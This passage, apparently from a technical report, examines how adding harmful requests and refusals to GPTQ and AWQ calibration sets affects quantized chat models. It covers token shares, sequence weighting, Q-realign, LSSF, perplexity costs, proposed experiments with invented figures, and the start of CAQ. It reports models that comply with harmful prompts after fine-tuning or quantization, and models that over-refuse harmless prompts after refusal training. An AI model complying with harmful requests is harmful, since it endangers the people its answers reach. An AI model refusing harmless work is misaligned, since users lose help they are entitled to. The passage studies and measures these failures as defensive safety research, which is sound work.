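| Calibration text | Accuracy on ambiguous questions | Stereotyped choices, job test | Stereotyped choices, CrowS-Pairs |
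|---|---|---|---|
| None (full precision) | 73.1% | 43.0% | 60.7% |
| C4 | 71.3% | 64.4% | 60.6% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 72.0% | 58.1% | 60.9% |
| StereoSet | 71.7% | 61.5% | 60.2% |

In the last two columns, 50% means no preference for either sentence. Replacing all the web text with sentences about stereotypes recovered at most 0.7 of the 1.9 points of accuracy that the C4 version had lost. It recovered 6 of the 21 points on the job test, which measures whether the model links occupations with one gender. Calibrating on CrowS-Pairs did not improve results on CrowS-Pairs itself.

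The result could differ for refusals, since they depend on how the model handles a whole conversation and these were short sentences. But it suggests that even an entirely relevant calibration set may change a 4-bit GPTQ model only a little.

### Counting tokens instead of examples

GPTQ's Hessian and AWQ's activation averages both add up over tokens, so the number of harmful examples is a poor measure of their influence. If a team collects 150 harmful requests with short refusals, at 80 tokens a pair, the total is 12,000 tokens, or 4.6% of the usual set of 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens.

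Setting the mix by number of examples can be misleading. A set with 64 harmful pairs of 80 tokens each and 64 web documents of 2,048 tokens each is half harmful by examples but only 3.8% harmful by tokens.

The number of sequences the safety examples fill also depends on whether the team packs them, which means joining texts end to end until they fill a sequence. *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (2025), for example, packed educational web pages into 256 sequences of 2,048 tokens for GPTQ. At that length, 150 pairs of 80 tokens each would fill only about six sequences.

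Padding means giving each example its own sequence and filling the rest with a meaningless token. An 80-token pair would then need 1,968 padding tokens. If the software includes those positions in the Hessian, much of the error that GPTQ minimizes will be error in reproducing the model's response to padding. Developers should check that their software excludes padding from the Hessian, or avoid padding.

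*Is C4 Dataset Optimal for Pruning?* (2024) also found that fuller sequences generally gave a better pruned model. It put between 5 and 25 question–answer pairs into each sequence and padded the remaining space. Sequences with more pairs contained more text, which may itself have helped.

A third arrangement keeps each exchange as a short sequence without padding. This resembles real use more closely than packing, but it also changes the activations, because the first token of a sequence produces extremely large ones in many language models. Separate sequences would add 150 such tokens to the calibration set, while packing would add about six.

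### Weighting by sequence

Some newer calibration methods give every sequence the same weight, whatever its length. Son, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Importance of a Multi-Scale Calibration for Quantization*, proposed one such method at Samsung, called MaCa. It draws sequences of several lengths, from 256 to 4,096 tokens, and divides each one's contribution to the Hessian by its length. With *M* sequences, where sequence *m* has *L*ₘ tokens and inputs *X*ₘ, the Hessian becomes

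*H* = (1/*M*) × the sum over *m* of (1/*L*ₘ) *X*ₘ*X*ₘᵀ

This can greatly change the effective safety share. The table shows the effect for 150 exchanges of 80 tokens each alongside 122 ordinary sequences of 2,048 tokens each.

| Arrangement and weighting | Weight of harmful exchanges | Weight of padding |
|---|---|---|
| Packed, equal weight per token | 4.6% | 0% |
| Separate, equal weight per token | 4.6% | 0% |
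| Separate and padded, with padding counted | 2.2% | 53% |
| Separate, equal weight per sequence | 55% | 0% |

With equal weight per sequence, each harmful token counts about 26 times as much as an ordinary one. GPTQ's rounding in the two-weight example switched at a share of about 36%, and only this last arrangement would have caused the switch. A team that moves from ordinary GPTQ to a method like MaCa therefore has to recalculate its safety share, even if the text stays the same.

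Sequence length also affects the Hessian when the subject of the text doesn't change. In one layer near the end of Qwen3-4B, Son and colleagues found that long sequences mainly activated the early input channels, while short ones also activated later channels. They calibrated on C4 throughout and kept the total at 524,288 tokens. An ablation separated the effects of varying the lengths and of weighting the sequences equally:

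| Calibration for GPTQ | 4-bit accuracy | 3-bit accuracy | 2-bit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length of 2,048 tokens | 54.90% | 41.73% | 42.35% |
| Several lengths | 56.00% | 42.65% | 44.81% |
| Several lengths, equal weight per sequence | 56.25% | 46.45% | 45.03% |

The gains may be smaller in ordinary use, because the experiment used groups of 128 weights only at 2 bits. The coarser grids at 3 and 4 bits badly damaged some models. Llama 3.1 8B scored about 35% at 4 bits both with and without MaCa, roughly the score expected from guessing on those eight tasks. With AWQ, MaCa raised the 4-bit accuracy of Qwen3-4B by only 0.35 points.

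Short sequences can improve a quantized model whatever they contain. If a team adds short harmful exchanges to long web documents and the model gets better, the length may be responsible rather than the harmful content. However, the shortest sequences in the experiment had 256 tokens, and many refusal exchanges are shorter than that. Jeon's Samsung blog post about the work, *On the Importance of a Multi-Scale Calibration for Quantization*, gives 128 tokens as an example of a shorter length.

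### Q-realign's 75% share

One quantization study, *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026), did vary the proportion of harmful prompts. Its goal was to repair models that had stopped refusing after fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B-Chat on Alpaca data with 10% harmful examples mixed in, which raised its attack success rate to 44.23%, and then tried to restore its refusals during quantization.

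Their method builds on OmniQuant, a quantizer that learns its settings by gradient descent. OmniQuant leaves the original weights alone and adjusts the scaling of each channel and the limits at which it clips large weights. Q-realign changes what those settings are optimized for:

1. Before fine-tuning, it runs 500 harmless and 500 harmful prompts through the aligned model and averages each prompt's activations at every layer.
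2. For each layer, it trains a linear probe, a simple classifier that separates the two kinds of prompt with a flat boundary. It trains on 80% of the prompts and tests on the rest, where the probes were more than 90% accurate at every layer.
3. It quantizes the fine-tuned model layer by layer, using 50 harmless prompts and 150 harmful ones from BeaverTails.
4. On harmless prompts, it minimizes reconstruction error. On harmful prompts, it ignores reconstruction error and pushes the activations towards the harmful side of the probe's boundary.

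The loss for a harmful prompt is

*λ* log(1 + exp(−(*v* · *h* + *b*)))

Here *h* is the prompt's average activation in the quantized model, *v* and *b* describe the probe's boundary, and *λ* sets the strength of the push. If *λ* is 1, a prompt on the boundary has a loss of 0.69. A prompt 3 units to the harmful side has a loss of 0.05, and one 3 units to the harmless side has a loss of 3.05. The method needs no refusals because the probe supplies the target.

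Tan and colleagues tested the models on AdvBench for harmful answers and on MMLU for accuracy.

| Model | Harmful share of calibration prompts | Attack success rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no repair | – | 44.23% | 48.30% |
| Q-realign, W8A8 | 75% | 8.65% | 47.77% |
| Q-realign, W8A8 | 50% | 15.77% | 47.69% |
| Q-realign, W4A16 | 75% | 13.63% | 45.36% |
| Q-realign, W4A4 | 75% | 2.88% | 28.36% |

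At W8A8, the repair lowered accuracy by half a point. At W4A16, the repair was weaker and lowered accuracy by about 3 points. The low attack success rate at W4A4 doesn't show that the repair worked, because the model's text had become less coherent and its accuracy was close to the 25% that guessing would give.

When all the calibration prompts were harmful, the attack success rate again fell sharply, but the model wrote incoherent text. Below 75%, safety got worse without any further gain in accuracy, so Tan and colleagues chose 75% as the default.

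The method also worked on other models damaged in the same way. For Gemma 2 9B, attack success fell from 67.11% to 4.02% and accuracy fell by 2.3 points. For Qwen2.5 7B, attack success fell from 60.38% to 5.78% and accuracy fell by 1.5 points. Repairing a 7B model took about 40 minutes on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the separation loss, because the main comparison doesn't include, as a control, the same fine-tuned model quantized by ordinary OmniQuant with the same 200 prompts. The study also describes the unrepaired model inconsistently. One passage says all the competing methods stayed in floating point, and another says the unrepaired model was quantized.

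### Why 75% doesn't carry over to GPTQ

In Q-realign, the harmful share *p* sets the balance between two losses. The separation loss has a weight of *λp*, and the reconstruction loss has a weight of 1 − *p*. The ratio of the first weight to the second is 3*λ* at the default share of 75% and *λ* at 50%. Tripling *λ* at a share of 50% would therefore give the same balance as the default, apart from the different number of prompts of each kind, so the 75% figure can't be interpreted without the value of *λ*.

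GPTQ has no *λ* and no second loss, so the share of safety data only determines how much weight reconstruction error on harmful requests gets relative to error on other text. At 100%, GPTQ would still minimize the error in reproducing the original outputs on every calibration token, while Q-realign at 100% reproduces nothing. Calibrating GPTQ on harmful requests alone could still damage the model, but Q-realign's failure doesn't show at what share that damage would begin.

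Q-realign and GPTQ also start from different models. Q-realign's probes come from the aligned model, so they preserve information about harmful requests that fine-tuning later makes less distinct. GPTQ uses only the model it is quantizing. Given the fine-tuned LLaMA2 model, it would be optimized to reproduce the behaviour that led to harmful answers on 44% of requests, and a larger share of safety data would give that behaviour more weight in the optimization.

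Tan and colleagues also repaired a LLaMA2 model that they had fine-tuned on clean data, which is closer to what a team with an aligned chat model would start with. The repair lowered its attack success rate from 3.07% to 0.77%. Because the rate was already low, even a perfect method could have lowered it by only about three points.

The study's count of 150 harmful prompts is slightly more informative than its 75% share, because it suggests that useful guidance doesn't require thousands of prompts. But the count excludes the 500 harmful prompts used to train and test the probes.

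### How many different requests?

The safety share controls the weight of harmful requests, but their variety depends on how many different requests are included. Copying every exchange ten times would multiply its contribution to GPTQ's Hessian by ten without adding new information.

A method for repairing fine-tuned models gives an indirect hint about how varied the safety data needs to be. In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) took harmful requests from PKU-SafeRLHF and had the aligned model write a refusal to each. They ran these exchanges through the model and used singular value decomposition, which finds the main patterns in a matrix, to identify the strongest directions in each layer's output.

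Zhou and colleagues separately fine-tuned the aligned model on 500 harmful answers and recorded how its weights changed. Reversing that change gives a "safety vector", which should make a model safer when added to its weights. They kept only the part of the vector that lay along the strongest directions, then added it to models that had largely stopped refusing harmful prompts after fine-tuning on task data mixed with harmful examples. For a Qwen2.5 7B model fine-tuned to classify news, the refusal rate on AdvBench rose from 9% to 100%, with no loss of accuracy.

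The results changed little with the number of calibration exchanges, and Zhou and colleagues settled on 128, the number Wei and colleagues had used. At 100 tokens each, those exchanges would amount to 4.9% of the usual calibration set.

GPTQ probably needs more variety than this, because it uses the inverse of the Hessian, which depends heavily on the weak directions. Those take more text to measure than the strongest directions, which show up in almost every example. In Llama 3.1 8B, most layers have 4,096 inputs, but one layer in each feed-forward block has 14,336. With 12,800 tokens of harmful exchanges, that layer has more inputs than there are tokens, so the exchanges leave some of its directions completely unmeasured. Ordinary text fills in many of these directions, but it can't show how the model uses them on harmful requests.

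### A test of five safety shares

A team could test how much safety data its own model needs by quantizing it with different shares of safety data, for example 0%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%, while keeping the total amount of text the same. The table shows how many 100-token exchanges make up each share of a 262,144-token set.

| Safety share | Tokens | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 13,107 | 131 |
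| 10% | 26,214 | 262 |
| 25% | 65,536 | 655 |
| 50% | 131,072 | 1,311 |

Even 5% safety data could matter, because *Quantizing Looped Transformers* found that a much smaller part of the Hessian changed GPTQ's results. The larger shares need a source such as BeaverTails, because all 520 AdvBench instructions would fill only about 20% of the calibration set.

With 0% safety data, the calibration set could consist entirely of C4. At every other share, the team would make two versions. The safety version replaces some of the web text with harmful requests and the model's own refusals. The control replaces the same text with harmless chat in the same template, also using the model's own responses. Each harmless exchange should be about as long as its harmful counterpart, and the team should pack both versions the same way.

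Suppose that the full-precision model refuses 94% of the harmful test prompts. These invented results show how the control changes the interpretation:

| Calibration set | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| C4 only | 88% |
| C4 with 10% harmless chat | 92% |
| C4 with 10% harmful requests and refusals | 93% |

Chat text of any kind recovered 4 of the 6 lost points, and the harmful content added only 1 more. Without the control, the harmful content would seem to have recovered all 5. A team with these results might reasonably use ordinary chat data and leave out the harmful requests.

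The test should cover both 4 and 3 bits. At 4 bits, the model may lose few refusals, as in most of the English results in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, leaving little to recover. Larger losses at 3 bits would make it easier to see a difference between shares of safety data, but the best share at 3 bits may not be the best at 4.

The team should repeat the whole experiment with about five random draws of text. Within each draw, the text added at 5% should also be in the 10% set, and so on, so that each larger share only replaces more of C4. Nine calibration sets, five draws and two bit widths make 90 GPTQ models. A smaller first attempt could use only the five calibration sets with shares of 0%, 10% and 50%, with three draws at 4 bits, which makes 15 models.

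AWQ needs its own test, but the team could start with 0% and 50% safety data. If replacing half of the calibration text doesn't change the AWQ model's refusals, smaller shares are probably not worth testing.

Two further comparisons would help explain any gain. Comparing 131 exchanges repeated five times, to reach 25%, with 655 different exchanges would show whether the gain came from the extra weight or the variety. Replacing the exchanges with requests alone, at the same share of tokens, would show whether the refusals were necessary.

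For each model, the team should count the prompts that change from refusal to compliance and those that change from compliance to refusal, and measure over-refusal on harmless prompts. A sensible choice is the smallest share of safety data that beats its control by more than the usual variation between draws of calibration data, if larger shares add little improvement.

The share with the highest measured refusal rate also tends to look better than it is. If four shares worked equally well and their measured refusal rates varied by chance with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the highest of the four would be about 1 point too high on average. The team should quantize the model again at the chosen share, using newly sampled calibration text, and test it on harmful prompts that were not used to choose the share.

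## What safety calibration costs in perplexity and task accuracy

Harmful requests in a calibration set can make the quantized model worse at other things in two ways. They displace ordinary text from a set of fixed size, and they shift the rounding to fit their own activations. There are no direct measurements of either effect for plain GPTQ or AWQ, so the evidence comes from experiments that replaced the default calibration text with other kinds of text.

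### Displaced text and compromise rounding

Removing some ordinary text to make room for safety data probably has a tiny effect on perplexity and accuracy. A safety share of 10% takes up about 13 of the usual 128 sequences. Williams and Aletras varied the number of C4 sequences when quantizing LLaMA-7B to 4 bits with GPTQ. Perplexity on WikiText fell from 6.13 with one sequence to 5.90 with 128, and mean accuracy levelled off after the first few. Since going from one sequence to 128 lowered perplexity by only 0.23, dropping from 128 to 115 should raise it very little.

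A team can avoid even that loss by keeping all 262,144 tokens of ordinary text and adding 29,127 tokens of harmful exchanges, which again gives a safety share of 10%. But GPTQ's Hessian per token is still 90% ordinary and 10% harmful, so the rounding is still a compromise between the two. In the two-weight example, GPTQ would still switch its rounding at a safety share of about 36%, whatever the size of the set. Adding more ordinary text reduces the compromise, but only by lowering the safety share, which also reduces the benefit.

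The formula for mixed text also limits how large the compromise can be. Let *E*_general and *E*_safety be the average reconstruction errors per token on the two kinds of text, *A* the best possible rounding for ordinary text alone, and *B* the best for a mixture with safety share *p*. Since *B* is at least as good as *A* on the mixture,

(1 − *p*) *E*_general(*B*) + *p E*_safety(*B*) ≤ (1 − *p*) *E*_general(*A*) + *p E*_safety(*A*)

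and therefore

increase in *E*_general ≤ *p* / (1 − *p*) × decrease in *E*_safety

When harmful text makes up 10% of the calibration data, the extra error on ordinary text is at most a ninth of the error removed from harmful text, but at 50% the two can be equal. Real layers can exceed this limit because GPTQ only approximates the best rounding, and a layer's reconstruction error is not the same as the model's accuracy. Still, the formula gives a reason to expect that a small share of harmful text will have little effect on perplexity and task accuracy.

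### The closest analogy

Chimoto and colleagues ran the most similar experiment. They mixed other kinds of text into a default English calibration set, keeping the number of tokens the same, and then quantized Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to 4 bits. The table shows Llama's perplexity on English Wikipedia, which was 7.327 before quantization.

| Calibration text | GPTQ | AWQ |
|---|---|---|
| English | 8.300 | 7.695 |
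| English with code | 8.302 | 7.658 |
| English with maths problems | 8.263 | 7.685 |
| Maths problems only | 9.064 | 7.743 |
| Ten languages, one tenth of it English | 8.184 | 7.688 |

Mixing code or maths into the calibration data did not noticeably harm performance on English. Calibrating on maths alone raised GPTQ's perplexity by 0.76 and AWQ's by only 0.05. Even a calibration set that was nine-tenths foreign-language text gave slightly better English perplexity than the all-English set, though for Qwen with GPTQ it was slightly worse, at 7.424 compared with 7.324.

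Llama's English task scores hardly changed either. With GPTQ, switching from the English set to the ten-language set changed accuracy from 53.9% to 52.9% on XNLI (which tests whether one sentence follows from another), from 78.6% to 78.9% on a story-completion test, and from 64.0% to 65.0% on a knowledge test. The standard errors were 1.0, 1.1 and 2.4 points respectively, so all three changes could be due to chance.

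The languages that the default set left out improved far more than English worsened. Llama's perplexity on Swahili fell from 8.73 to 7.22 with GPTQ, but only from 5.94 to 5.87 with AWQ. The best language mix lowered GPTQ's average perplexity over ten test languages by 3.52, while no choice of language lowered AWQ's by more than 0.35. GPTQ calibrated on English also had a worse ten-language average (21.6) than 4-bit rounding without calibration (19.6). The two-weight example showed the same pattern on text left out of the calibration set.

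A modest share of safety data would help GPTQ considerably, with almost no loss in perplexity or task accuracy, if harmful requests behaved like Swahili. They may help less, because Swahili differs from English in nearly every token, while a harmful request in English shares most of its words and grammar with harmless ones. The ten-language set was also very varied, whereas a few hundred similar refusals could act more like the maths problems, which did no damage as part of a mixture but hurt performance when used alone.

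### Calibrating for one subject

Replacing the whole calibration set produced larger trade-offs. He, Yin and colleagues quantized Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct to 4 bits, calibrating on either WikiText or questions on a single subject (*Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation*, NeurIPS 2025). The table gives the Llama results, averaged over five runs. Perplexity is the mean over two test texts.

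| Method and calibration text | Perplexity | Commonsense | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, WikiText | 16.29 | 65.2% | 31.2% | 34.8% |
| GPTQ, maths questions | 19.87 | 63.2% | 36.9% | 32.2% |
| GPTQ, code questions | 19.34 | 62.8% | 29.8% | 39.3% |
| AWQ, WikiText | 15.86 | 65.3% | 36.5% | 38.7% |
| AWQ, maths questions | 18.41 | 64.2% | 41.9% | 35.9% |
| AWQ, code questions | 18.26 | 63.9% | 33.4% | 44.6% |

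With GPTQ, calibrating on maths questions raised the maths score by 5.7 points, lowered the code score by 2.7 and the commonsense score by 2.0, and raised perplexity by 22%. AWQ's scores changed nearly as much as GPTQ's, which conflicts with Chimoto and colleagues' results. By analogy, a calibration set of only harmful requests might lower scores on ordinary tasks by a few points. The study did not test partial replacement, so it can't show how much of that drop would remain if harmful requests replaced only 10% of the set.

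The code scores may be unreliable. The paper's text reports a code score of 44.3% for Llama calibrated on C4, but the results table lists 35.8% for GPTQ and 39.9% for AWQ. Qwen's code score with GPTQ also fell unexpectedly with more calibration data, from 57.7% with 16 sequences to 34.0% with 128.

A result from reasoning data bears on how varied the harmful requests should be. He et al. calibrated Llama with GPTQ on reasoning questions of different difficulty. Compared with WikiText, hard questions improved the maths score by a relative 7.1% and raised perplexity by 8.2%. A mixture of easy, medium and hard questions kept most of the maths gain, at 6.2%, and raised perplexity by only 2.1%.

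Calibration text that matches the test doesn't always give the best score. *Evaluating the Generalization Ability of Quantized LLMs* (2024) calibrated LLaMA2-7B on one dataset and tested it on others of the same type. With 4-bit GPTQ and no worked examples in the prompt, the model scored 53.8 on the SQuAD reading test after calibration on SQuAD, but 57.3 after calibration on another question set, SearchQA.

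The benchmark also included toxicity detection, where the model labels comments as toxic or not. On the ToxiGen dataset, with two worked examples in the prompt, the 4-bit GPTQ model scored 68.4% after calibration on ToxiGen and 75.5% after calibration on a set of adversarial comments. AWQ scored 75.2% after calibration on ToxiGen and 65.5% after calibration on the adversarial comments. Labelling a comment is a different skill from refusing a request, but these results suggest that harmful calibration text won't necessarily help with harmful test prompts, and that a set that works for one quantizer won't necessarily work for the other.

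### Models that barely react to the text

Paglieri, Dash and colleagues (2024), in *Outliers and Calibration Sets have Diminishing Effect on Quantization of Modern LLMs*, found that the choice of calibration text hardly mattered for five of the six models they tested. They quantized the models to 4 bits with GPTQ and AWQ, using either good web text or random punctuation. Llama 1, 2 and 3, Mistral 7B and Command-R 35B did about as well with punctuation as with web text, but punctuation badly damaged OPT-6.7B, a model from 2022. Even calibrating on a test's questions and answers made no statistically significant difference to the score on that test.

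Paglieri and colleagues link the difference to outliers, extremely large activations in a few channels. These were larger in OPT than in the newer models, and OPT's activation patterns varied more across languages. Much early evidence about calibration comes from OPT, including Lin and colleagues' test with medical abstracts and company emails.

They also question how much of an effect Williams and Aletras found from the source of calibration data. With GPTQ, mean accuracy varied between random draws from one source with a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.4 points, and the best and worst of 50 calibration sets were 0.9 to 1.6 points apart. Even if all five sources were equally good, 50 draws with a standard deviation of 0.25 points would typically span about 1.1 points by chance. The GPTQ results are therefore compatible with the source having no effect.

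Tests of other quantizers mostly agree. *DuQuant* (2024) found that the calibration dataset had a relatively minor effect on LLaMA2-7B, and *LoopQuant* (2026) found a moderate effect on mean accuracy, even with 4-bit activations. But careful selection can still help. *Coverage-Based Calibration for Post-Training Quantization via Weighted Set Cover over Outlier Channels* (2026) found that calibrating on 128 selected samples instead of 128 random ones raised MMLU scores by 1.1 to 1.6 points with 4-bit GPTQ, and by 1.2 to 1.5 with AWQ. For LLaMA-2-13B with AWQ, the score was 53.5% with random samples, 54.6% with selected ones and 55.0% before quantization.

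Effects are larger at very low bit widths and can be gains or losses. When Jiang and colleagues quantized Llama 3.1 70B to 2 bits, their mixture with benchmark questions raised GPTQ's mean accuracy from 36.7% to 39.0% and lowered AWQ's by 0.1 points. The full-precision model scored 72.2%, so both 2-bit versions would be poor substitutes for it. For Mixtral 8x7B at 3 bits, the mixture lowered GPTQ's accuracy on one science test by 1.4 points.

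If a model's weights round the same way whatever the calibration text, safety data will neither harm nor help it, because either effect requires the harmful text to change the rounding. Unchanged accuracy at 4 bits is therefore not evidence that safety calibration worked well, since it may have had no effect. Refusals may be more sensitive to the calibration text than these benchmarks are, in which case safety data could still help. Counting the refusals of a chat model calibrated on random punctuation would be an easy way to check, but nobody seems to have done it.

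### When perplexity rises and accuracy doesn't

WikiText perplexity can make safety calibration look worse than it is, because perplexity depends on the exact probability of every token, while accuracy depends only on which answer the model ranks highest. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of 0.60 and the nearest alternative 0.25. If quantization lowers the correct word's probability to 0.55, perplexity on that word rises 9%, from 1.67 to 1.82, but the model still picks the same word.

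When Williams and Aletras quantized Vicuna-13B with GPTQ, calibrating on news articles instead of C4 raised its WikiText perplexity from 6.21 to 6.37, but its mean accuracy was 66.1% with both. By contrast, when they pruned Vicuna-7B using ten different samples of news articles, its perplexity stayed close to 12.7, but its accuracy on one set of yes-or-no questions ranged from 57.0% to 71.6%.

WikiText perplexity also tends to be lower when the calibration text resembles WikiText. Williams and Aletras quantized six LLaMA and Vicuna models with GPTQ, and in five of them calibrating on Wikipedia gave the lowest WikiText perplexity of the five sources, with no matching advantage in accuracy. *TWLA* (2026), which stores each weight as one of three values, found the same advantage for matching text with both WikiText-2 and C4. *Fractional Power-of-Two Quantization for Efficient and Effective Multiplier-Free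 LLM Inference* (2026) reported perplexities of 7.53 to 7.59 for Llama 3 8B after calibration on WikiText-2, and 7.62 to 7.66 after calibration on C4.

Chat text, harmful or not, resembles Wikipedia less than web pages do, so replacing web pages with refusals could raise WikiText perplexity even if the harmful content had no effect. Comparing the safety set with a control set of harmless chat removes most of this problem. It also helps to measure perplexity on text closer to real use, such as the full-precision model's answers to ordinary questions outside the calibration set.

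Perplexity is still a useful warning sign. Across their calibration sets, Chimoto and colleagues found that lower perplexity tended to go with higher accuracy in English, but the rank correlation was −0.70 on one test and only −0.21 on another.

### Which tasks to check

A developer should test the abilities that users rely on, and commonsense questions are a weak substitute for most of them. To answer such a question, the model compares a few given options, while a maths solution or a program runs to many tokens, any of which can be wrong. In experiments by He and colleagues, Llama quantized with GPTQ scored 31.2% on maths when calibrated on English text, but 16.7% when calibrated on Japanese. Paglieri and colleagues found that the calibration language made no difference to newer models, but they tested only perplexity and commonsense questions.

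| Ability | Common test | Number of items | Standard error at 70% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU | 14,042 | 0.4 points |
| Maths | GSM8K | 1,319 | 1.3 points |
| Following instructions | IFEval | 541 | 2.0 points |
| Code | HumanEval | 164 | 3.6 points |

IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. None of the calibration studies described here tested this, although users of a chat model would quickly notice if it stopped following such instructions. Each HumanEval problem is worth 0.6 points, so a 2-point drop means little without several calibration draws or a second set of coding problems. Comparing the two models item by item, as with refusals, makes each test more sensitive.

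### Over-refusal as a cost

A model that refuses more harmful requests may also refuse more harmless ones, which most users would notice more than any other drawback. Plain GPTQ should probably avoid this, because it is designed to reproduce the original layers' outputs, so a shift towards refusing more than the original model did counts as an error, like any other deviation.

Training on refusals differs from calibrating with them, and can make a model refuse harmless requests. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an uncensored version of Llama 3 on harmful requests paired with refusals. They then removed the harm from those requests and kept the rest, so that a question about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. The model refused 3.6% of these harmless versions before training and all of them afterwards. When harmless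 conversations made up 80% of the weight in training, it still refused 71%. In another test, a model trained on ordinary conversations alongside the refusals refused 96% of the maths problems in GSM8K. The training loss rewards the words of the refusal, and the model learns to produce them in response to harmless parts of the request.

Rounding errors can cause over-refusal even if GPTQ's objective doesn't reward refusals. Xu and colleagues compressed only the key-value cache, without using any examples of refusals, and tested the models on the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest. Llama 3.1 8B refused 7.6% of them at 16 bits, 7.2% at 4 bits and 30.4% at 3 bits. Qwen2.5 7B's refusal rate rose from 4.8% to 97.2% at 4 bits. Both models also complied with more of the harmful prompts, so neither had simply become more cautious. Badly rounded weights could also cause over-refusal, as in the photography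 example.

Existing measurements don't settle whether safety calibration causes over-refusal. *QuantiBias* found that quantized models did not start refusing harmless requests, but it did not add harmful requests to the calibration set. A team could test this by using the method of Xue and colleagues to turn its harmful calibration requests into harmless versions, which it would keep out of the calibration set. If safety calibration causes over-refusal, it should appear on these harmless versions first.

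Over-refusal after safety calibration should also be compared with the full-precision model's rate. Suppose the original refuses 7.6% of harmless prompts, ordinary GPTQ lowers this to 5%, and safety calibration raises it to 7%. That is 2 points higher than with ordinary GPTQ, but the quantized model has only moved back toward the original's behavior, which it was meant to preserve. Users will still see more harmless prompts refused, and adding more harmless prompts to the calibration set wouldn't fix this, because GPTQ would be reproducing the original correctly.

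### A decision with invented figures

Suppose a team takes five samples of ordinary text and uses each to calibrate two 4-bit GPTQ versions of a model. For the safety version, 10% of the calibration data is harmful requests and refusals. For the control, that 10% is harmless chat. The figures below are invented, and each is the safety version's result minus the control's. The team tested each version on 1,000 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones, and accuracy is the mean over several tasks.

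| Measure | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate, points | +2.1 | +3.4 | +1.6 | +2.9 | +2.5 | +2.5 | +1.6 to +3.4 |
| WikiText perplexity | +0.04 | +0.06 | +0.05 | +0.03 | +0.07 | +0.05 | +0.03 to +0.07 |
| Accuracy, points | −0.3 | +0.2 | −0.4 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.4 to +0.2 |
| Over-refusal, points | +0.8 | −0.4 | +1.2 | +0.4 | 0.0 | +0.4 | −0.4 to +1.2 |

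Refusals and perplexity both rise by more than the variation between draws can explain. But perplexity varies so little between draws that a team can detect changes too small to matter, and this rise is small. If the control's perplexity is about 7.1, the rise is 0.7%, or about 0.05. Williams and Aletras saw a difference of 0.07 for Vicuna-7B just from switching between ordinary calibration sources.

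The accuracy loss could be zero, and the interval makes a loss of more than 0.4 points unlikely. If the team had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to 0.5 points, the safety version passes. A single pair of models could not have shown this, because with a typical standard deviation of 0.2 points for each model, two models that are equally good on average would differ by 0.5 points or more about 8% of the time. Draw 2 alone would have suggested that safety calibration improves accuracy, and draw 3 alone that it lowers it by nearly half a point.

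Over-refusal is still unresolved. If the team's limit was 1 point, an interval that reaches 1.2 doesn't show that the limit was met, so the next step is to test more harmless prompts.

How much each change matters depends on what users send. Suppose that out of a million requests, 1,000 are harmful and 10,000 are harmless but sound dangerous. At the mean values, the safety version refuses 25 more of the harmful requests and 40 more of the harmless ones. A 0.1-point drop in accuracy on the other 989,000 would add about 1,000 wrong answers, although benchmark questions are harder than most requests and the true change may be zero. The team might well accept 40 needless refusals to prevent 25 harmful answers, especially if those answers could do serious damage. If refusals of harmful requests had risen by 0.3 points instead of 2.5, the safety version would prevent only three harmful answers,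 and ordinary chat text would be the better choice.

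## Keeping ordinary text and changing the quantizer's objective

Safety calibration changes only the calibration text, but Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) propose changing the quantizer's objective instead in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*. They argue that post-training quantization (PTQ) weakens safety because reconstruction error is an incomplete objective, and that a better objective can preserve a model's safety training using Wikipedia text and no harmful prompts. They first posted the method as Alignment-Aware Quantization in November 2025 and renamed it Contrastive Alignment Quantization (CAQ) in March 2026.

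### Two errors of the same size

Reconstruction error measures how far the quantized model has moved from the original, but not in which direction. Suppose a chat model can begin its response to a harmful request with one of three words. The pre-trained model, before alignment training, would usually begin with "Sure". The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Model | "Sorry" | "Sure" | "This" |
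|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Aligned | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Quantized, version A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Quantized, version B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Some quantizers compare predictions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ:

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = the sum over tokens of *p* log(*p* / *q*)

Versions A and B both diverge from the aligned model by 0.028, but version A has moved towards the pre-trained model and is more likely to comply. An objective that refers only to the aligned model gives both versions the same score. CAQ adds the pre-trained model to the objective to distinguish them.

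### How CAQ works

CAQ builds on a quantizer by Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *OstQuant*, which reshapes weights and activations before rounding them. Between two matrices *W*₁ and *W*₂, it inserts a rotation *O* and a diagonal matrix of scaling factors *Λ*, then undoes both:

*xW*₁*W*₂ = (*xW*₁*OΛ*)(*Λ*⁻¹*O*ᵀ*W*₂)

The two sides are equal without rounding. A good choice of *O* and *Λ* spreads extreme values over many channels, so the rounded model makes better use of the few grid points available. AWQ's scaling resembles *Λ* without the rotation. OSTQuant learns four of these pairs in each transformer block, then merges them into the weights so they don't slow down the finished model.

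OSTQuant's objective, KL-Top, compares the quantized and aligned models only on the tokens that the aligned model considers most likely. Hu and colleagues chose this because a calibration set of 1,000 samples or fewer gives a noisy signal about the thousands of unlikely tokens. CAQ keeps this term and adds another. For each input, it takes these steps:

1. It computes the next-token probabilities of the pre-trained model (*p*_PT), the aligned model (*p*_FT) and the quantized model (*p*_Q).
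2. It selects a target set, the *k* tokens with the highest *p*_FT.
3. It selects a contrastive set, the *k* tokens with the largest difference between *p*_FT and *p*_PT.
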